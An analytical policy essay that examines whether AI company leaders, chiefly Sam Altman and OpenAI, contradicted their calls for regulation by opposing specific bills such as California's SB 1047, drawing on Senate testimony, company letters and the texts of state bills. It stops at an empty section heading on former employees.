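# The gap between AI leaders' calls for regulation and their opposition to specific bills

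## What the charge is and how to test it

Since 2023, the chief executives of the few companies that train the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have asked governments to regulate the technology. Legislators in several US states, and more recently in Congress, have written bills to do that, and these companies or their trade groups have often opposed them. Critics conclude that the companies support regulation in general but resist specific bills. The companies answer that anyone can want a law and still object to a bad one.

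AI leaders' calls for regulation are easy to document. On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed meeting on AI, mostly with technology chief executives. Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* reports his account that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. This is a *general call*, meaning a public statement that AI should have rules, without a commitment to the text of any bill.

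### What frontier bills require

The bills at issue apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. Most cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure of computing power. California, New York and a pending Massachusetts bill add a revenue test of $500 million a year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with international rules through June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, it counted three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably too low, since developers seldom publish how much computing a model took and outsiders have to estimate it. Still, the thresholds leave out universities and small start-ups.

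The core duty is to write a *safety framework*, a plan for testing a model for severe risks and acting on the results. The developer must usually publish the plan, with commercial secrets blacked out where necessary, and review it about once a year. It must then assess each model against the risks that the bill names. All the state bills cover models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human control. Newer ones add the risk that people lose control of the model. Most of the current bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

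Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois allow 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, but all three require a report within 24 hours when someone's life is in immediate danger. Most of the bills protect employees who report dangers. Penalties are usually fines that the state's attorney general seeks in court, and California's 2025 law caps them at $1 million per violation. Liability is a separate and more serious matter because it determines whether a developer must pay for damage its model causes.

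Legislators have disagreed most about outside checks. In an *independent evaluation*, an outside body tests a model. In an *audit*, an outside body checks whether the company follows its own rules. California's legislators added a requirement for outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, and the law now requires developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. A similar requirement was dropped from New York's RAISE Act before it was signed, while Illinois kept one.

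| Bill | Where | What happened, and when | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Precautions against catastrophic harm, ability to shut a model down |
| SB 53 | California | Governor signed it, September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act | New York | Governor signed it, December 2025; in force from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports |
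| SB 315 | Illinois | Legislature approved it, 2026 | As SB 53, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| HB 4668 | Michigan | Pending in June 2026 | Safety framework, mandatory outside checks |
| S. 2630 | Massachusetts | Pending in June 2026 | As SB 53, with outside checks optional |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US House | Sponsors introduced it, July 2026 | Federal safety rules for frontier developers |

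### Where a company can act on a bill

California's procedure is fairly typical. A legislator, known in California as the bill's author, introduces the bill. One or more policy committees hear it, an appropriations committee weighs its cost, and the full chamber votes. The other chamber then repeats the process, and the governor signs or vetoes the bill.

A company puts a *registered position* on the record by submitting a letter through an online portal to the bill author's office and the committee that will hear the bill. One set of the California Senate's *Committee Rules* for 2025–26 requires the letter to be on letterhead, carry a signature and refer to the latest version of the bill. The committee does not promise to reflect letters that arrive less than seven business days before the hearing. Staff list supporters and opponents in a public analysis that members read before they vote.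 At the hearing, two witnesses a side normally testify, and everyone else gives only a name, an organisation and a stance.

Lobbyists can take positions between support and opposition. *Final Status Report on Major Legislation for Business* (2025), from the business lobby CalChamber, separates "Oppose" from "Oppose Unless Amended", and companies also file "support if amended". These labels signal that a group wants to negotiate. In LA Metro's *State Legislative Recommended Positions* (2018), staff at Los Angeles's transport agency recommended opposing a bill unless it was amended. The next step was to tell the bill's author and work to get the agency's priorities into the text. The Senate committee's rules, however, provide for noting only letters that clearly say "Support" or "Oppose" to the current version of a bill. A company with a conditional position may therefore be left out of the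 analysis or listed there as a plain opponent.

A registered position can also become outdated, because it applies to one version of a bill on one date. *Position Letters*, guidance from a California Assembly committee, makes organisations responsible for sending a new letter when their stance changes and for citing the current text. If a bill changes in June and a company sends nothing, its April letter is weak evidence of what it thinks of the new version.

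Much of a company's influence on a bill happens outside this record. A company can ask the bill's author for an amendment in a private meeting. It can stay silent and let an association oppose the bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed a California disclosure bill for AI developers and Colorado's broader AI bill in 2024, according to its *Testimony* list. A company can also press the appropriations committee, where many bills stop in the *suspense file*, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. Once a bill passes, the company can appeal to the governor, who can veto it. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes with legislative leaders in exchange for signing, so the text may still change after both chambers have voted.

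In California, the letters in which companies explain their positions on bills are public records, but CalMatters (2026) found that the legislature did not post them online. Staff provide them on request, one bill at a time. KPBS's *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 lawmakers killed two bills that would have put the letters online. An outsider can therefore quickly learn that a company opposed a bill, but learning why takes more work, and judging the company's consistency depends on those reasons.

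### The charge

David Evan Harris made the accusation to the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee on 17 September 2024. Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, then advised a Californian civil society group that drafted AI bills. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, he said that almost all the chief executives of the major AI companies had called for regulation, and that he had attached a sample of their statements to his written testimony. But he said their lobbyists came to legislators with "a goal to kill or hobble" AI bills. He suggested drily that the lobbyists might not be in touch with their bosses, and advised the senators to take the chief executives at their word.

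In California, he said, lobbyists would come to legislators late in the process and ask them to replace "shall" with "may", which would make a requirement such as "a developer shall test its models" optional. Some lobbyists worked for named companies and others were "hiding behind industry groups". He added that legislators told the civil society groups behind bolder bills to weaken them, sometimes over many rounds. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, summed up what he had heard from technology companies over the years: "we're in favor of regulation, just not that regulation."

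The journalist Garrison Lovely had made the same charge a month earlier over SB 1047, California's first frontier safety bill. His article *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) pointed out that no major AI company supported the bill, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed it. State lawmakers have complained too. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation* covers a joint news conference where legislators of both parties from Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Virginia urged the industry not to block AI rules.

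The strongest version of the charge is that AI companies' general calls for regulation and their opposition to specific bills work together. The calls earn goodwill and make a company look responsible, while its lobbyists keep any binding requirement from passing. On this view, the company's objection changes with each bill, from the wording one year to the choice of legislature the next, so no bill could ever satisfy it. If that is true, the company gives up nothing by calling for regulation.

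Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who testified beside Harris, described a version of this gap that is hard to defend. She told the senators that companies often say the science of AI safety is too young for any regulation. She said this amounts to admitting that they do not know how to make these systems safe while asking the public to trust them. A company that asks for rules now and also says any rule now would be premature contradicts itself, whatever the bill says.

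Harris's testimony is good evidence that the practice exists but weak evidence about which companies do it. He named no company and quoted no amendment when he described the "shall" and "may" requests. The two California bills he named as his own work dealt with deepfakes and elections, and he was speaking as an advocate whose side had lost ground in negotiation. What happened to the audit duties fits his description better than anything he cited. In SB 53, a duty to hire an outside evaluator became a duty to say whether one was hired. CSIS attributes the fragility of audit duties to industry opposition, but it does not identify the companies that asked for the change.

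Defenders reply that the bill was badly drafted and the company would support a better one, that fifty different sets of state rules would be unworkable however good each one is, and that severe AI risks are a national matter for Congress. OpenAI made roughly the third argument to the author of SB 1047 in 2024. Harris himself gave the second and third some support. He told the senators that many different state laws would cost companies more than one clear set of rules, and that licensing, registration and liability would be very expensive for a single state to enforce.

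### Three questions

Opposing one bill does not in itself contradict a call for regulation, which only implies that the company would accept some rule. Regulation can mean very different things, such as requiring a company to publish a plan, pay an auditor, get a licence before training a model, or answer in court for what a stranger does with the model. Toner, who wants more regulation, told the same hearing that some kinds inhibit innovation quite a lot. A company can sincerely want a published framework while sincerely objecting to strict liability.

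The trouble is that this defence never runs out. Any company can use it against any bill, forever. It becomes checkable only when someone compares what the company asked for, what it objected to, and what it did next:

1. Did the call ask for the duty the bill imposes?
2. Could a change of text or legislature meet the objection?
3. Did the position change once it was met?

In an invented example, the chief executive of a company called Alder tells a Senate committee in March that the law should make developers test powerful models before release. The following January, a state legislator introduces a bill that would require developers to test each model for severe risks and to pay for any serious damage a model causes, even if they tested it properly. Alder formally opposes the bill.

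So far there is little evidence for the charge. Alder asked for testing and never mentioned liability, so its call covers half the bill. If its chief executive had said in March that developers should pay for the harm they cause, its opposition to the bill would already look bad.

Alder's reasons in the letter then matter more than the label. If Alder asks the bill's author to delete the liability clause and keep the testing, an amendment can meet that objection and preserve the duty Alder called for. If Alder says that only Congress should set such rules, no amendment will help, but a federal bill with the same testing duty would. If Alder says that nobody yet knows how to test these models well enough to write a law about it, neither an amendment nor another legislature can satisfy it, and the letter contradicts what its chief executive asked for in March. An amendment can also remove the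 duty itself, which is the trap Harris described. Alder might ask for "shall test" to become "may test". If the author agreed, Alder could support the bill and appear consistent, though the bill would no longer contain the duty it had called for. An amendment counts in a company's favour only if it leaves that duty in place.

Suppose the author then deletes the liability clause in May. If Alder files a new letter in support, the drafting reply was true and the charge fails in this case. If Alder moves to neutral, the result is mixed, because it called for mandatory testing and still won't support a bill that requires it. If it stays opposed and now objects that the testing itself costs too much, the charge looks strong. If Alder sends a supportive letter while its trade association keeps opposing the same text, the letter is weaker evidence against the charge, at least until Alder publicly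 disagrees with the association or shows that it tried to change the association's position.

Often the bill dies on the suspense file with the liability clause still in it, so nobody finds out what Alder would have done if the clause had been removed. Alder's sincerity then remains untested, and its response to the next bill with a testing duty is better evidence.

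## Altman's 2023 proposal to license powerful models, and what became of it

Most calls for AI regulation don't specify what companies should have to do, so it is hard to tell whether a later bill matches them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was unusually specific. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that developers of the most powerful models should need a government licence, and that the government should be able to revoke it. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

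### What Altman asked for

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows his request getting firmer as the hearing went on. In his opening statement Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Later John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day, and Altman gave three:

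1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, enforce safety standards, and withdraw the licence from developers that broke them.
2. The standards would include specific tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the model and say whether it met the standards.

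Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from a federal commission. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke a licence, even though Graham had pointed out that a company could lose its business as a result.

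On the day Altman proposed licensing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary and that only some AI tools might need a licence. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, and no regulation of the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI companies, supported Altman on both the licence and the agency. It is therefore unfair to say that the industry as a whole asked for licensing in 2023 and then fought it.

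Altman's written answers to the senators' follow-up questions, dated 22 June, are a little softer. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "the development of" registration, disclosure and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. He noted that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He suggested that a licensed developer might have to assess a model's risks before release and use the best available security and safeguards.

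### How a licence would work

Altman never set out the full procedure, but his answers suggest roughly this sequence. A developer that plans a model above the legal threshold registers the project with the government. The developer tests the model for the dangerous capabilities that the agency has listed, and outside experts check the results against the agency's pass marks. If the model passes, the developer may release it, but the agency can revoke the licence if the developer later breaks its conditions.

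Licensing differs from the state laws that followed mainly in what happens when the regulator doesn't act. Under a law like SB 53, a developer releases a model when it chooses and risks a fine afterwards. Under a licensing system, the developer bears the burden of proof and must wait for the agency's approval, so a slow or understaffed agency delays the release. Marcus made the same point by comparing licensing to the Food and Drug Administration's process, in which a drug company must persuade outside scientists that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it.

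It is less clear whether the permission would come before training or before release. Altman's opening statement covered both "development and release". When Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked him about a six-month pause in AI development, he rejected the pause but said that what mattered was audits, testing and safety standards that a model must pass *before training*. In his answer to Kennedy, he put the tests before deployment. A licence for release keeps a dangerous model away from customers, but the model still exists on the developer's computers, where someone could steal it or the developer could use it internally. A licence for training could stop the developer from making the model, but the agency would have to decide before anyone could test it.

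### What he left open

Altman described two ways to set the threshold that would decide which companies need a licence. The easier way, he told Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, was to measure the computing power used in training, though the number would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate.

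Each kind of threshold has a drawback that Altman did not discuss. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so a computing threshold can require a licence before training begins. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, so a capability threshold works best for a licence to release. Legislators mostly chose computing thresholds, and the 10^26 operations in later state bills is the kind of threshold Altman called easiest.

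When Ossoff pushed him for examples of capabilities, Altman named persuading or manipulating people and helping to create novel biological agents. The first example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, earlier in the hearing. He had said the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do in 2023. But Marcus had already told the senators about a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which people's views changed after they used opinionated language models. If persuasion was the threshold, some 2023 models might already have crossed it. Altman was answering off the cuff and had offered to send something more thoughtful, so the inconsistency is weak evidence of bad faith. Still, much of the proposal depended on a definition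 that nobody had written.

Altman left it to Congress to define which models the license would cover. In his written answers, he called that an open question, along with how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

It was also unsettled which tests a model would have to pass. Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests required before release. Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own process, which the company was "constantly refining". A safety board reviewed the most novel models. Sometimes OpenAI set numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse, and sometimes it judged that its understanding of the risks had become stable enough. That is probably an honest account of how a developer worked in 2023, but an agency cannot easily refuse a licence under such a standard because it needs a defined threshold for failure.

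Altman's answers were vaguest on liability. Durbin asked what AI law should learn from Section 230, the US statute that shields internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Altman said AI needed a new framework and he did not yet know the right answer. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue, Altman said the law was outside his expertise, then added that companies should bear clear responsibility. Hawley proposed a federal right to sue AI companies as an alternative to a new agency, because he expected the companies to capture any agency. Altman asked whether people could not already sue, and said clearer consumer protection laws would be good.

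He was more careful in writing. He said responsibility should be shared among the developer, the companies that build on its model and the users, according to what each controls. He suggested that courts might look at whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had got around them. He warned that strict liability rules could push companies to restrict what users may do, and that lax ones would let companies profit while society bore the harm. These answers did not commit OpenAI to paying for damage that someone else does with its model after the company has taken reasonable care, so when later bills raised liability, OpenAI could object without contradicting what Altman had said in 2023.

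He said more about *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though he used the looser term "open source". He told the senators that regulation should leave room for open-source projects, start-ups and independent researchers, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He conceded that smaller models can still cause great harm and should follow some rules. He did not answer the harder question of what happens to an open-weight model above the threshold. Revoking a licence would do little about copies that thousands of people had already downloaded, so the agency would have to get its decision right before release or, in effect, forbid open release of such models.

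### The May 2023 post on superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a plan for a more distant problem. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) concerns systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", which the three thought could conceivably arrive within ten years.

In "Governance of superintelligence", a May 2023 post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the leading developers would need to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project, or the developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, backed by a new organisation. The yearly limit goes further than anything in the state bills because it would slow a developer down even if its models were safe, whereas a licensed developer could move as fast as its models passed the tests.

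They also proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would oversee every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Tracking computing and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could start following the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them binding.

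The IAEA is an imperfect model for regulating AI. Quartz noted that North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that the agency's director general said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. Altman had admitted to the senators that calling for a similar body sounded naive, but argued that the US could make it work because of its influence over the supply of specialised chips.

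The most important passage in the post for the charge of inconsistency covers what the founders wanted to leave alone. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. They also wrote that the systems of that time carried risks about as large as those of other internet technologies. So within a week of asking for licences, OpenAI had put in writing that they should not apply to any product it was then selling. This fits what Altman told Hirono, but someone who heard only that OpenAI wanted government licences could easily have missed this exemption.

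### The EU AI Act

European legislators were already working on a binding law when Altman proposed licensing. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and puts heavy duties on a "high-risk" class, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Montgomery told the Senate that this was close to what IBM wanted, because it regulates uses. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT fits the scheme badly, since the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. The drafters had to decide whether to treat such systems as high-risk.

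Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), published in TIME on 20 June 2023, reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI regulation while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, TIME used freedom of information requests to obtain documents recording the company's dealings with EU officials. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's listing of the article, *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU*, gives a more precise alleged aim, which was to avoid having OpenAI's AI-powered tools considered "high-risk".

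Some of the amendments OpenAI proposed appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June. Digital Watch calls this the final text of the law but adds that a last round of negotiations was still to come. The text was the Parliament's position for those talks, so the vote does not show that OpenAI's wording became law. It also does not show that OpenAI caused the changes, because many other companies and governments were trying to influence the same clauses.

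OpenAI's later objections do not reflect very badly on Altman's call for licensing. He asked for licences for future models above a high threshold, and OpenAI then objected to heavy duties on tools that were already on sale. This is what one would expect from the limits in the superintelligence post.

Altman had also endorsed other rules without limiting them to future models. When Blumenthal suggested independent testing labs and labels that tell users how far to trust a model, Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important. He also told Hawley that some regulation on AI and elections would be wise and that people should know when they are talking to an AI. Risk management and documentation, two of the duties in the EU's high-risk class, overlap with the testing and disclosure he had praised. A company that wanted those duties for current models could have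 asked the EU to write a separate, lighter set for general-purpose systems. Seeking to leave the class without any replacement rules would be much harder to defend. We can't tell which of these OpenAI was doing from its objection to the "high-risk" label alone.

The timing of OpenAI's position also matters, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before Altman's testimony, and companies had long been arguing over its text. If OpenAI took a position before 2023 and then asked for stronger rules, it may have changed its mind as its models improved. Seeking amendments after the hearing would be harder to excuse. The second of the three questions has a fairly clear answer, since OpenAI sought amendments and the Parliament's text contained some of them. The third depends on whether OpenAI then supported the amended law, and the Parliament's vote came too early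 to settle that.

### The May 2025 testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that the US would need "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" to keep winning in AI. He said the country should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune contrasted this with his 2023 proposal for a federal agency to license and audit models.

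Altman is also widely reported to have opposed requiring government approval before companies release AI systems. Whether this reverses his 2023 position depends on the question he was answering, which paraphrases of the exchange leave unclear. If he was asked about AI products in general, he could have given the same answer in 2023, when he told Hirono that existing models did not need a licence. If he was asked about the most capable models, he rejected what he had requested two years earlier, when he called for tests that a model must pass before anyone could deploy it. Critics who treat the remark as a reversal assume he was asked about the most capable models.

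The words that Fortune quotes are more useful because they do not depend on the question. A licence that an agency can refuse will sometimes slow a developer down, and that is much of its purpose. In 2023 Altman treated delay as a normal part of safety. He told Hawley that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and that he expected developers would sometimes need to pause. By 2025 his condition for good regulation was that it should not slow American companies. A very fast licensing agency could meet both descriptions, but it is hard to believe that anyone who still wanted a licensing agency would describe good regulation this way.

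Altman had already raised the worry behind this change in 2023. Asked at the hearing about the dangers of creating an agency, he first named the possibility that it would slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead. He treated this as a risk to manage while building the agency, but two years later he used the same worry to argue for lighter rules. A person can honestly change their position this way, especially if rival countries have caught up in the meantime. But then the 2023 proposal is no longer his position, and neither OpenAI nor its critics should cite it as if it were.

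### Did he drop the licence?

Altman asked for a specific duty, but the first of the three questions is still hard to answer because legislators never produced a bill to match his call. None of the state bills described earlier requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

Some federal lawmakers moved toward Altman's proposal in principle. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, told the 2023 hearing that he would reintroduce a bill for a digital commission, though Congress would still have to define its powers. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for legislation that included licensing by an independent oversight body. An outline has no clauses to amend and no committee vote, so a company can welcome or ignore it with little consequence.

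Legislators had not turned Altman's licensing proposal into any of the bills at issue, which weakens the common charge that OpenAI asked for licensing and then lobbied against a licensing bill. SB 1047, the state bill OpenAI opposed in 2024, would have imposed different duties, and OpenAI opposed it partly on the ground that Congress should act. That opposition needs its own defence, because the 2023 testimony doesn't settle whether it was justified.

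The audits are a better test of whether OpenAI's actions match Altman's testimony. His third request was for outside experts to check whether a model met set safety thresholds. Illinois's audits check compliance and do not provide that independent evaluation. It is not known whether OpenAI was among those who wanted outside checks removed from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If it was, it opposed something its chief executive had specifically requested under oath.

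Altman seemed sincere to both Marcus and Blumenthal when he called for licensing. Marcus, who had spent part of the hearing attacking the industry, said that from the next seat Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious. Blumenthal complained about industries that say they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", but said that the witnesses in front of him seemed genuinely willing. At the September 2024 hearing with Harris, he repeated the complaint without making that exception.

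The proposal placed little burden on OpenAI, whether or not it was sincere. It covered only future models, above a threshold that someone else would have to set, and it depended on a Congress that Welch had just said could not keep up with technology. Marcus also warned that heavy rules can keep small companies out, which gives large ones a reason to ask for them. A chief executive could have said everything Altman said in 2023 out of real fear or out of a wish to look responsible. His later actions would be more likely to reveal his motive. If he was frightened, he would presumably have kept asking for a licence as the models got stronger, since he had tied the need for it to their strength.

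Altman said in 2023 that licensing would become necessary as systems approached AGI. By that reasoning, the case for it should have grown stronger between the two hearings, but at the second he asked for rules that would not slow companies down. This is the strongest point against him here. He may have had good reasons, such as competition with China or doubts that any agency could hire enough experts. Still, his position moved away from regulation without any bill having tested it. OpenAI's 2026 call for mandatory federal rules moves back towards regulation in general, but it revives the 2023 proposal only if those rules let an agency block a model before its release.

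## SB 1047: what it required and who opposed it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, nine months after Altman asked Congress to license powerful models. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It did not include licensing, but it covered a good part of what Altman had described to the senators, which makes it a better test of the companies' calls for regulation than anything Congress took up in 2023.

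The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Legislators had rewritten it several times, and some of the best-known attacks on it concern clauses they had already deleted or narrowed.

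### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but it could not lower the $100 million cost threshold.

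In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's computing threshold. The bill therefore probably covered no model then on sale. Altman had put the same limit on his own proposal, so OpenAI could not easily object that the bill covered models that were too small.

The bill aimed to prevent *critical harms*. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information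 that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

A developer would have met the main duties in this order, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024):

1. **Before training**, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the tests, the conditions for a shutdown, and enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full text on request.
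2. **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, add safeguards, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The same rules applied to the company's own use of the model for anything beyond training and evaluation.
3. **After release**, a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year. From 2026 an outside auditor had to check compliance annually, and the company had to publish a redacted version of the report. It had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

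The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled. It did not require a kill switch in models that others had already downloaded, though opponents kept saying it did.

Employees could report a model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. Existing California law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

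Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. The law California adopted a year later capped penalties at $1 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers.

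The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's thresholds and its rules for auditors.

### What the companies had already promised

Wiener's main argument was that the bill turned existing promises into law. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 and made more at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments range from ones that closely match the bill to ones that barely overlap with it.

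| Duty in SB 1047 | Closest voluntary promise | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks before release | White House: testing inside and outside the company before release | Records that let outsiders repeat the tests |
| Write and publish a safety plan | Seoul: publish a safety framework by the next summit, in early 2025 | A legal duty to follow it |
| Protect the model from theft | White House: security for unreleased models | Protection in place before training starts |
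| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Seoul: stop if risk stays above limits the company itself sets | A legal standard that a court could apply |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | White House: share information about risks with governments | A deadline and a named recipient |
| Hire an annual compliance auditor | White House: some testing by independent experts | A check on compliance as well as on the model |
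| Be able to shut the model down | None | The whole duty |
| Protect whistleblowers | None | The whole duty |

The Assembly committee similarly wrote that the June draft's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". So a company that had made these promises had little basis for arguing that testing for severe risks was impossible or pointless.

A company that had made voluntary safety promises could still object to the bill's legal consequences. Under a voluntary promise, the company decides how much risk is too much, and nothing happens if it misjudges. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could ask a court to review that judgment after a disaster, when almost any decision to release would look careless. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Wiener's answer from the hearings, that "we don't know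 who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they will face. A new chief executive could abandon a voluntary promise. The worry was plausible, since OpenAI had removed and reinstated its chief executive within a week in November 2023.

### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter of opposition on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the bill's focus on safe development and "the intent behind some of its provisions", but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China.

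Kwon named the bill's safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement powers and the new board, but he objected only that a state would hold these powers. He wrote that biological and nuclear risks belong with federal agencies that have the expertise, and that states hiring for the same work would spread a small pool of experts more thinly. He did not argue that the tests were wrong, the audits unworkable or the penalties too high, and he asked for no amendment.

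Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". His criticism is fair, because Kwon's complaint about the attorney general and the board would apply to any state body that enforced any frontier safety law. The article also reports Wiener's view that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill could be implemented. That goes too far, since Kwon never said so, though he didn't dispute it either.

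Kwon's second reason was economic. He cited a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the top Democrat on the House science committee, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. The bill defined developers by what they trained, wherever they were headquartered, so a company that moved to Texas and kept selling in California would have had trouble escaping it. In the same letter, published by the House Science Committee (2024), Lofgren backed the whistleblower protections and a proposed public computing cluster, neither of which Kwon mentioned.

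He wrote that states could still act on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and could help build data centres. So OpenAI was opposing any state law on the severe risks that Altman had described to the Senate, but not all state regulation of AI.

This is at least consistent with 2023, when Altman asked Congress for licensing. But Kwon also offered federal bills as the better route. He introduced them as part of a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and listed three that OpenAI had endorsed. By his description, one gave congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing, and one funded AI education. In August 2024, then, OpenAI opposed a bill with binding safety duties while supporting three federal bills that, as he described them, would not require it to do anything.

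A federal bill with the same duties could have met OpenAI's objection, but an amendment to SB 1047 could not. Under its final text, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and its audit rules had to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. If Congress had passed the law Kwon wanted, that law could have displaced California's. Until Congress acted, SB 1047 would have imposed binding duties on developers.

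### The former employees

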